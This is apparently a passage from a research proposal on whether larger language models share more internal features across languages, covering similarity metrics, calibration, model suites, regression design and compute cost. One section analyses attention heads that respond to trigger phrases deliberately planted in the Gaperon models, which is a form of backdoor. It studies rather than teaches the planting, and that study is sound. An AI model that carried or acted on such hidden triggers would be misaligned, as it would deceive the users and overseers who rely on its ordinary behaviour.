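Suppose $X$ and $Y$ contain unrelated random numbers, with $n$ rows and $d_x$ and $d_y$ columns. One might expect CKA to be close to zero. But its numerator adds up $d_x d_y$ squared values, and none of these can be negative. If every column has a variance of 1 and the columns are uncorrelated, then

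$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^{\top}Y \right\rVert_F^2\right] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

The denominator of CKA grows more slowly. When both tables have $d$ columns, the chance level is about $d/(n+d)$, or roughly $d/n$ when there are many more sentences than dimensions. For neighbour agreement, the chance level is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

which does not depend on the width at all. The table applies these formulas to the widths of the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with $k = 10$.

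| Sentences | CKA by chance, 270M model (640 dimensions) | CKA by chance, 27B model (5,376 dimensions) | Neighbour agreement by chance, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

Real activations are usually concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. But with a thousand sentences, the larger model could still have a much higher CKA between English and Chinese just because its activation vectors are longer.

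Depth matters when researchers report only the best result. To compare two models, they often calculate a score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. With $M$ pairs, the expected maximum for unrelated data is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much the scores vary and $C$ is a constant. A 40-layer model offers more chances for a high score than a 16-layer one. Comparing languages within a single model usually means comparing each layer with itself, so $M$ is only 16 or 40, but the highest layer still has the same advantage in the deeper model.

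Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They break the pairing between the rows of $X$ and $Y$, recalculate the score, and repeat this 200 times. They then find the threshold $\tau$ that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, usually 1. For example, a large model with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets a calibrated score of 0.17, while a small model with 0.45 and 0.10 gets 0.39. If researchers report the highest layer, they must also take the highest layer in every shuffle. Calibrating each layer first and then choosing the best one still favours deeper models.

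They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. Using 1,024 captioned images, they compared language models with vision models in 204 pairs. Before calibration, CKA correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size. Neighbour agreement still correlated with ability at about 0.85 after calibration. The models became more alike in which items they place close together, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry converged.

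The study compares different models rather than languages within one model, so it can't settle whether larger models share more between English and Chinese. The bias in CKA also affects comparisons between languages within one model, because both tables get wider when the model does. Researchers can calibrate these comparisons in the same way, by shuffling which Chinese sentence goes with which English one. The shuffle should keep sentences from the same document together or swap them only with similar groups, since the method assumes that all pairings would be equally likely if there were no real relationship.

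### Attention heads in three sizes of Gaperon

Researchers can also ask whether two languages depend on the same parts of the model. Each attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that respond to the trigger phrases planted in the Gaperon models. Antoun and colleagues compared dictionary features for the same phrases. The study of heads included the 24B model, so there are three sizes to compare.

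For each head, the researchers took its average output on text with the real French trigger, inserted it into runs with a similar but meaningless phrase, and measured how much more likely the French continuation became. They counted the ten heads with the largest effect as the French trigger heads, and found the German ones the same way. The overlap between the two lists was 0.18 in the 1B model, 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B.

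Larger models have more heads, which makes it less likely that two lists of ten coincide by chance. If a model has $N$ heads and both lists are random, the expected number in common is $100/N$. The probability of exactly $x$ heads in common, and the expected overlap score, are

$$P(x) = \frac{\binom{10}{x}\binom{N-10}{10-x}}{\binom{N}{10}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[J] = \sum_{x=0}^{10} \frac{x}{20-x}\,P(x)$$

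According to Godey and colleagues, the models have 16, 32 and 40 layers, each with 32 heads.

| Model | Heads | Expected in common by chance | Overlap by chance | Measured overlap | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 512 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 3 of 10 |
| 8B | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 5 of 10 |
| 24B | 1,280 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 6 of 10 |

Chance explains almost none of the overlap. Even if the lists could include only heads from the upper third of the layers, roughly where most of the listed heads lie, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. This chance overlap also falls as model size increases, so it can't have produced the rise in overlap.

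The rise itself is less certain, since it is only three extra heads. If the 1B and 24B models had the same tendency to share heads, a rise from 3 to 6 out of 10, or a larger one, would still occur nearly one time in five. This estimate is rough because it treats the heads as independent. Lasnier and colleagues also describe the French results for the 1B model as very noisy. Noise puts unimportant heads into the top ten, and these are unlikely to match the German list. The smallest model's overlap might therefore be low because the measurement worked poorly. The 24B model also has a different architecture from the other two.

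The heads that set the output language in ordinary text are more relevant to the question than the trigger heads. The researchers found them by replacing an English context with a French, German, Italian or Spanish one. These heads overlapped substantially between languages in all three models, but the researchers report an increase in overlap with model size only for the trigger heads.

A shared head is also much weaker evidence of sharing than a shared feature. The head that French and German had most in common produced quite different outputs for the two languages. The directions of these outputs were closer to perpendicular than those for a trigger and ordinary text in the same language. The same head can cause the model to write in French at some times and in German at others, and a dictionary would probably represent these two effects as separate features.

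### Changing a feature in several languages

None of these measures shows that a shared feature has the same effect in each language. To find out, researchers can change the feature and see what the model does.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test. While a model worked on a maths problem in one language, the researchers replaced the values of features that were also active in another language with their values from that language, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. A small change suggests that the model uses these features in the same way in both languages.

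They ran the test with an ordinary dictionary and with one whose training also rewarded similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. The extra reward raised the shared fraction in Phi-3-mini from 1–17% to 9–39%, although the model was the same. It also raised the CKA of the feature activations in nearly every layer of all five models.

The swaps did not become correspondingly less disruptive. Disruption per shared feature fell in all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but in only 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of the 16 in Gemma. Part of the drop in Qwen may be an artifact, because dividing by a larger number of shared features automatically lowers the figure. Researchers can thus raise both the overlap and the similarity scores by changing how they train the dictionary, without making the features more interchangeable.

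Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that make a model start translating. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer. They searched in four settings:

- English to Chinese, with instructions in English;
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese;
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese;
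- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English.

In each model, 22 features passed the selection in all four settings (the equal numbers are a coincidence). All 22 would be shared across languages by an overlap count.

The researchers then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. Only one feature in each model did this clearly and consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. When the researchers extended the test to a total of 23 language combinations, doubling the Gemma 2 feature helped in every one, and doubling the Gemma 3 feature helped in all but one,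 translation from Arabic to English with Arabic instructions.

So most features that recur across languages may have little to do with the behaviour that led researchers to them. But "one out of 22" understates how many have a similar effect in each language. In all four settings, removing another Gemma 3 feature, in layer 12, lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, and doubling it lowered the score by 1 to 6 points. The model's performance clearly depends on this feature in every language tested, although the feature doesn't switch translation on or off. A feature with a weak effect may still be important, because other features may do the same job when it is missing.

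The choice of dictionary affects this test too. A preliminary search with a sparser dictionary for Gemma 3 found only four suitable features, about a tenth as many as with the dictionary the researchers used. The two models also belong to different generations, so the results are not a comparison of sizes.

The effects of interventions would be hard to compare between a small and a large model, partly because a better model has less room to improve. Before any intervention, Gemma 3's translations scored 8 to 18 points higher than Gemma 2's in almost every setting, and doubling its feature helped less. Larger models may also have more redundant components. When Lasnier and colleagues switched off the heads that the French trigger shares with ordinary French, only the 1B model became noticeably worse at French. They suggest that training on so much French gave the models other ways to produce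 it, but the 1B model was also trained on plenty of French, so size may have played a part.

Raw effects are therefore a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes. A fairer method would first compare languages within each model, using the kind of ratio that von Rad and colleagues calculated for neurons. If every effect is half as large in the bigger model, the ratio stays the same.

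## A study design that isolates model size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need a model suite, a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, data and tokenizer. Many model families share a name but do not meet this definition.

### What a suite makes possible

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. Every model processed the same amount of text per training step, so checkpoints of different sizes from the same step were trained on the same text.

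Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used these checkpoints in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* to find out when models of different sizes learn simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Above a certain size, the models generally learned a task after a similar number of tokens. In one task, the attention heads that copy a name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in every size of model that learned the task. The Pythia models all have the same training data, so this is a comparison between sizes, whereas similar timing in unrelated models could have been a coincidence of their data. Tigges and colleagues say they can't tell whether their results hold outside the Pythia family.

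Pythia can't show whether larger models share more features across languages, because its training data are English. Biderman and colleagues considered using a multilingual dataset but did not feel qualified to judge the quality of existing ones.

### Multilingual families

The table compares Pythia with six multilingual families.

| Family | Languages | Sizes | Training tokens | Tokenizer | A true suite? |
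|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | English | 8, from 70M to 12B | 300B at every size | Same | Yes |
| BLOOM | 46 | 6, from 560M to 176B | 341B up to 7.1B, then 366B | Same, 250,680 tokens | Yes, up to 7.1B |
| XGLM | 30 | 4, from 564M to 7.5B | Up to 500B | Same, about 250,000 tokens | Nearly |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 1.7B, 9B and 22B | About 4T for 9B and 22B | Same, 128,000 tokens | No |
| Apertus | 1,811 | 8B and 70B | 15T | Same | Yes, but only two sizes |
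| Gaperon | Mainly English and French | 1.5B, 8B and 24B | 3T for 1.5B, 4T for 8B | Same for 1.5B and 8B | No |
| ATLAS | 420 | 20, from 9M to 8.5B | 1T at every size | Same, 64,000 tokens | Yes |

BLOOM is the best starting point. According to *BLOOM* (2022), its training corpus contains about 341 billion tokens, and the five smaller models each trained on that amount. The 176B model is better left out because it trained on another 25 billion repeated tokens and used a different number format. Among the other five, the two smallest processed half as much text per step as the rest, and the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights) was lower in larger models. These differences are hard to avoid because developers routinely adjust both settings to model size.

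BLOOM's tokenizer also uses a fairly similar number of tokens per word in several major languages: 1.15 in English, 1.17 in French, 1.18 in Hindi, 1.34 in Arabic and 1.58 in Chinese.

The number of layers in XGLM models doesn't rise steadily with size. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2.9B model with 48 layers and a 7.5B model with only 32. This makes a trend with size harder to interpret, but it also lets us study depth. The 1.7B and 2.9B models have equally long activation lists, and the 2.9B model has twice as many layers, so comparing them shows the effect of depth. Lin and colleagues also gave some of the rarer languages more weight than they had intended, but they used the same data for the whole family, so this error is the same for every model size.

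EuroLLM's developers changed the training data between sizes. They trained the 22B model on the best English web pages from the start, but used those pages for the 9B model only in its last two stages. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also describes new mathematical data, a different source of English pages for the later stages, and 60 billion extra tokens of books and code. The developers have since fine-tuned the 9B model again with the 22B model's recipe, but the differences in pretraining remain.

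Apertus (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) has public intermediate checkpoints and covers far more languages than the others. But it comes in only two sizes, so it would be more useful for checking whether a trend found in smaller models continues at 70B. Lasnier and colleagues mention that Apertus, like Gaperon, contains planted trigger phrases, so researchers could also repeat the comparison of trigger features on it.

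*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest design. It studies how performance depends on model size, data and the number of languages, and its 774 training runs include models of 20 sizes trained on the same mixture of 420 languages. English makes up 5% of the mixture, and French, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and many others make up 1.4% each. The appendix gives 1 trillion training tokens per model, but the main text gives 1 billion. The smaller figure must be a mistake, because even the smallest models were set to train for at least 30,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, which is more than 15 billion tokens.

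These 20 models could also be used to separate the effects of depth and width. Four of them, with between 289 and 662 million parameters, all have 18 layers but differ in width. One of those four and two other models have the same width, with 1,408 numbers in their activation lists, but have 18, 21 and 24 layers. If outside researchers can obtain the weights, this is a better set of models than BLOOM.

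The table leaves out Gemma 3 and Qwen3 because their mix of training languages is not public. Gemma 3 also isn't a suite, since its sizes were trained on different amounts of text. It was also trained on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. This could hide an effect of size, because a small model might learn some of the larger model's behavior.

Gemma 3 does have a large public collection of dictionaries. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, also used public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and a 9B model from Qwen3.5, the generation after Qwen3. The families with the most convenient dictionaries are not the ones with the best-controlled training, so researchers studying BLOOM or XGLM will probably have to train their own dictionaries.

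### Three meanings of "all else equal"

If two models of different sizes train on the same text, the larger one uses more computing power and usually ends up predicting text better. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to hold training text, computing power or prediction quality equal, and checkpoints let them try each option on the same models.

Comparing models trained on the same number of tokens is the simplest choice, and it fits this study's question. Both BLOOM models would be the final versions, each trained on 341 billion tokens. Any difference between them would include all the effects of greater size, such as better predictions.

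Equal compute means that both models used the same amount of computing power in training. A standard estimate, which Longpre and colleagues also use, is

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. BLOOM 7.1B has 12.6 times as many parameters as BLOOM 560M, so it reaches the smaller model's total compute after only 27 billion tokens. The comparison is then between the finished small model and an early checkpoint of the large one. This is the relevant comparison for a developer who has a fixed budget and wants to know which size to train.

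Loss measures prediction error, so two models with equal loss on the same text predict it equally well. Researchers can find the checkpoint of the large model whose loss matches the small model's final loss. If the models use different tokenizers, researchers should measure loss per byte of text, as von Rad and colleagues did, because loss per token depends on token length. The losses should also match in each language, because two models with the same average loss could differ a lot in Chinese.

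The equal-loss comparison tests whether model size affects feature sharing across languages other than by improving predictions. The larger model has usually seen less text by the time its loss matches the smaller model's. Bayazit and colleagues found much higher overlap in BLOOM 1B after 341 billion tokens than after 6 billion, so seeing less text could lower the larger model's score. If the larger model still shares more features, neither more training nor better overall predictions can explain the difference. If it doesn't, size may still increase sharing by improving predictions.

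Checkpoints are imperfect substitutes for finished models. BLOOM's developers lowered the learning rate on a schedule planned for 410 billion tokens. After 27 billion tokens, the 7.1B model's learning rate was still about 99% of its peak, while the finished 560M model's had fallen to about 10%. Models often improve as the learning rate falls, so the early checkpoint is probably worse than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Longpre and colleagues avoided most of this problem by keeping the learning rate constant until the last tenth of training. Von Rad and colleagues used a similar schedule and measured transfer between languages only while the rate was constant.

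BLOOM also has few checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted eight for the BLOOM size with the fewest, so a matching checkpoint may not exist. If it doesn't, researchers could measure the checkpoints on either side and estimate the value in between.

### Models, texts and layers

The main study would use the five BLOOM models from 560M to 7.1B, with the four XGLM models as a replication. Both families' training data include English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. Some pairs of these languages share a script and others don't, and the study should report each pair separately.

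The study can use FLORES+, which has 1,012 test sentences with human translations into all six languages. Human translations are preferable to the machine translations in Anthropic's experiment because a model's translations may contain wording that is easy for a similar model to match. Anthropic tested paragraphs, so the study needs longer texts too. Belebele, a multilingual reading test, has suitable passages, but Qian and Scherrer point out that they come from FLORES sentences, so agreement between the two collections would not be independent confirmation. NTREX-128, another collection of translations, could provide an independent check.

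Each pair of languages needs two reference scores at every model size, one for unrelated texts and one for paraphrases in the same language. The main result would be the translation score minus the unrelated-text score. A supplement would report the other corrections and the number of shared features, so that readers can see whether the choice of measure matters.

The study should compare layers at the same relative depth, which BLOOM makes easy. The three smaller models have 24 layers and the other two have 30, which means that depths of one sixth, one third, one half, two thirds and five sixths all fall on whole layers:

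| Model | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M, 1.1B and 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3B and 7.1B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Layers at the same relative depth in different models don't always serve the same function. Qian and Scherrer copied activations from successful translations into failing ones, one layer at a time, to see what each layer contributed. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, information about the sentence's content began to carry over at layer 17, and the choice between languages other than English was settled around layer 24. The order was the same in the two other models they tested, but the exact positions varied. A study that measured only the halfway point might therefore measure one model just before such a change and another just after it. To avoid this, researchers should use an average over the three middle depths as the main score, and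 decide on it before they see any results.

### Dictionaries

For each model and depth, the researchers would train TopK dictionaries, which keep L0 equal across languages, with every combination of these settings:

- five widths: 16,384, 32,768, 65,536, 131,072 and 262,144 features;
- three sparsity levels: 32, 64 or 128 active features per token;
- five seeds.

That makes 75 dictionaries per layer and 1,875 for the five BLOOM models. All the dictionaries would train on the same text, with equal shares of the six languages.

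The dictionary widths span a factor of 16 because the right width for each model is uncertain. BLOOM 7.1B's activations have four times as many dimensions as BLOOM 560M's, so the grid allows comparisons at equal width, at equal width per dimension, or with the larger model's dictionary more than four times as wide. Researchers would also record each dictionary's reconstruction error in every language so they could compare models at equal error. A dictionary trained jointly on all five models could be a further check.

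### The regression

Let $S_{m,i}$ be the corrected overlap for model $m$ with dictionary $i$, for one pair of languages, averaged over the texts and the three middle depths. The basic regression is

$$S_{m,i} = \alpha + \beta\log_2 N_m + \gamma\log_2 w_i + \delta\log_2 k_i + u_m + \varepsilon_{m,i}$$

where $N_m$ is the model's size, $w_i$ the dictionary's width and $k_i$ its number of active features per token. The slope $\beta$ is the change in overlap each time the model doubles in size, with the dictionary's settings held fixed. The term $u_m$ is the amount by which a particular model lies above or below the trend for reasons of its own, and $\varepsilon_{m,i}$ covers the remaining variation, including the seed.

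Model size should exclude the embedding table, which holds a starting list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Biderman and colleagues recommend this for most analyses of Pythia, and it matters even more in models with a large multilingual vocabulary. The table accounts for 46% of the parameters in BLOOM 560M and 15% in BLOOM 7.1B. Without it, the five models range from 302 million to 6.0 billion parameters, a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings.

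The same data can test the other matching rules. For equal width per activation dimension, researchers replace $w_i$ with $w_i/d_m$, where $d_m$ is the length of the model's activation list. For equal reconstruction error, they replace both dictionary terms with the error. The choice changes the slope in a predictable way. If $\log_2 d_m$ rises by $\rho$ with each doubling of model size, the slope at equal width per dimension is

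$$\beta' = \beta + \rho\gamma$$

In BLOOM, the activation list doubles twice while model size doubles 4.3 times, so $\rho$ is about 0.46. Suppose the overlap rises by 0.010 with each doubling of the model and falls by 0.025 with each doubling of the dictionary, because wider dictionaries split more features by language. Then $\beta'$ is about −0.002, so the same measurements show a clear increase under one rule and practically none under the other.

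The basic formula assumes that a change in width has the same effect in every model. Adding a term for the product of $\log_2 N_m$ and $\log_2 w_i$ would test this. If the effect of width differs greatly between small and large models, the study should report a slope for model size at each width instead of a single slope.

The test should also allow for a negative slope, because a small model has less room for separate features in every language and might therefore share more of them. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to the training data makes a model worse at each one, but less so in larger models. Small models therefore seem short of room, though the study did not measure whether they share more features as a result.

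### Why more paragraphs don't help

A thousand paragraphs can measure the overlap in one model very precisely, but that model is still only one point on the graph of overlap against size. The point may lie above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to size, such as the model's random starting weights. Using more paragraphs can't remove this deviation or the variation between dictionary seeds.

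If $x_m = \log_2 N_m$ and each model has $n$ dictionaries, the standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}{\sum_m (x_m - \bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the spread of the models around the trend and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the spread between dictionaries of the same model. More dictionaries shrink the second term in the numerator. Only more models, or a wider range of sizes, reduce the effect of the first.

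Nobody has measured $\sigma_u$ for this score. If it is 0.02 and dictionary variation is negligible, the smallest slopes that would be statistically significant at the 5% level are:

| Models | Smallest significant change per doubling of size |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, 5 sizes | 0.019 |
| BLOOM and XGLM, 9 models | 0.011 |
| A new suite, 6 sizes trained 3 times each | 0.006 |

For comparison, if the corrected overlap doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 between BLOOM 560M and BLOOM 7.1B, the slope would be 0.023 per doubling. A study using only the BLOOM models could just detect an effect that large, but would probably miss one half as big. With only two models, as in Anthropic's comparison, a straight line passes through both points, which leaves no way to estimate the scatter around it.

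A handful of models can establish little. Across a range that contains six Pythia sizes, Tigges and colleagues report correlations between model size and the number of components in a circuit of 0.60 for one task, 0.72 for two others and 0.90 for the fourth. With six independent points, a correlation of at least 0.72 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, and one of at least 0.60 about one time in five.

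Von Rad and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they tested whether the tokenizer affects transfer between languages. They used the 16 combinations of tokenizer and language pair as their data points, rather than the thousands of sentences behind each one. For transfer from English into the other language, the confidence intervals extended almost half a percentage point in each direction, and all of them included zero. Counting each sentence separately would have made the same differences look far more certain.

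### Cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models on one H100, a common AI chip. For the 2B model, a dictionary with 2 million features trained on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours. For the 9B model, one with 5 million features trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. Training each of these with five seeds would take about 20,000 hours, and varying the width or sparsity would add to that.

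Their description of the method also gives a way to estimate the cost for other models. Each feature needs one encoder direction and, on average, decoder directions for about half of the layers. With six operations per parameter and token, the total number of operations is

$$C_{\text{CLT}} \approx 6\,F\,d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)T$$

for $F$ features, an activation list of length $d$, $L$ layers and $T$ training tokens. This formula reproduces both of Ameisen and colleagues' totals to within 3%. The second total is about 18 times the first. More features and more text account for a factor of 7.5, and the larger model's extra layers and longer activation list account for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

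An SAE needs only one decoder direction per feature, so its cost is

$$C_{\text{SAE}} \approx 12\,F\,d\,T$$

Training an SAE with 65,536 features for one layer of BLOOM 7.1B on 1 billion tokens would take less than two hours. The table applies both formulas at half the chip's maximum speed, which is what Ameisen and colleagues assumed.

| Part of the study | H100 hours |
|---|---|
| All 1,875 SAEs for BLOOM | 2,900 |
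| The same grid for XGLM | 2,300 |
| SAEs for two earlier checkpoints of each larger BLOOM model, at one width and sparsity | 220 |
| Cross-layer transcoders for BLOOM, 2 million features and five seeds | 5,500 |

The SAE grid for both families would take about a quarter as much compute as five seeds of Ameisen and colleagues' two examples. It makes sense to use SAEs for the full grid and train cross-layer transcoders at one setting, to check whether the kind of dictionary changes the conclusion. The actual chip time would be higher than estimated, since small jobs often use chips inefficiently and some runs fail.

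Storage could be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Saving the activations of five layers in all five BLOOM models for 1 billion tokens would take about 113 terabytes. Researchers could avoid this by training many dictionaries at once on activations they compute as needed and then discard.

Training a new suite is also feasible. Six models from 100 million to 3.2 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, would take about 2,100 H100 hours by the $6ND$ estimate. Von Rad and colleagues' training times suggest that the real figure may be about twice that. They trained 39 models, with 1 billion parameters and up to 30 billion tokens each, in 4,330 hours on one kind of chip and 2,930 on another. That is nearly 190 hours per model, while the formula predicts about 100. Training every size three times would therefore take roughly 6,000 to 13,000 hours, plus the compute for the dictionaries.

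The main reason to build a new suite is to repeat the training runs and measure how much two models of the same size differ by chance, which can't be done with BLOOM or XGLM. Von Rad and colleagues' public code would be a useful starting point, because their experiment already used a tokenizer built for five languages and similarly filtered text in each.

### What each result would mean

Researchers should write down their interpretation of each possible result before training the dictionaries. Otherwise they could choose whichever width, layer or correction gives the clearest trend.

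| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Overlap rises with size in both families, under every matching rule | Strong evidence that size increases sharing within this range |
| It rises at equal width but not under the other rules | Coarser dictionaries for the larger models probably produced the trend |
| It rises under every rule except equal error | Size may matter, but splitting in the wider dictionaries could be hiding it |
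| It rises in one family only | The effect depends on the training recipe or mix of languages |
| It rises at equal tokens but not at equal loss | Size probably increases sharing by making the model better, so a better-trained small model might share as much |
| It shows no trend, and the confidence interval excludes a slope of 0.01 or more in either direction | Size has little effect in these models, and Anthropic's result probably has another cause |
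| It shows no trend, but the confidence interval is wide | The study had too few models to tell |
| It falls with size in both families | Small models may share more because they have less room |

The limit of 0.01 per doubling of model size is a judgement. It corresponds to a change of about 0.04 across the BLOOM models, less than half the change from 0.10 to 0.20. By the estimates above, a slope that small would be hard to exclude even with BLOOM and XGLM together, so a convincing negative result would probably need the new suite.

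A significant slope in BLOOM and a non-significant one in XGLM could easily come from the same effect, since XGLM has only four sizes. The study should claim a difference between the families only if a direct test shows that their slopes differ significantly.

Even a clear result might not extend to current models. BLOOM trained on 341 billion tokens, and Apertus trained on 44 times as much text. If small models develop the same shared features as large ones when they train for longer, a trend in BLOOM could shrink or disappear in models trained on trillions of tokens. Measuring both Apertus models at several checkpoints would show whether the gap between them narrows as training continues.
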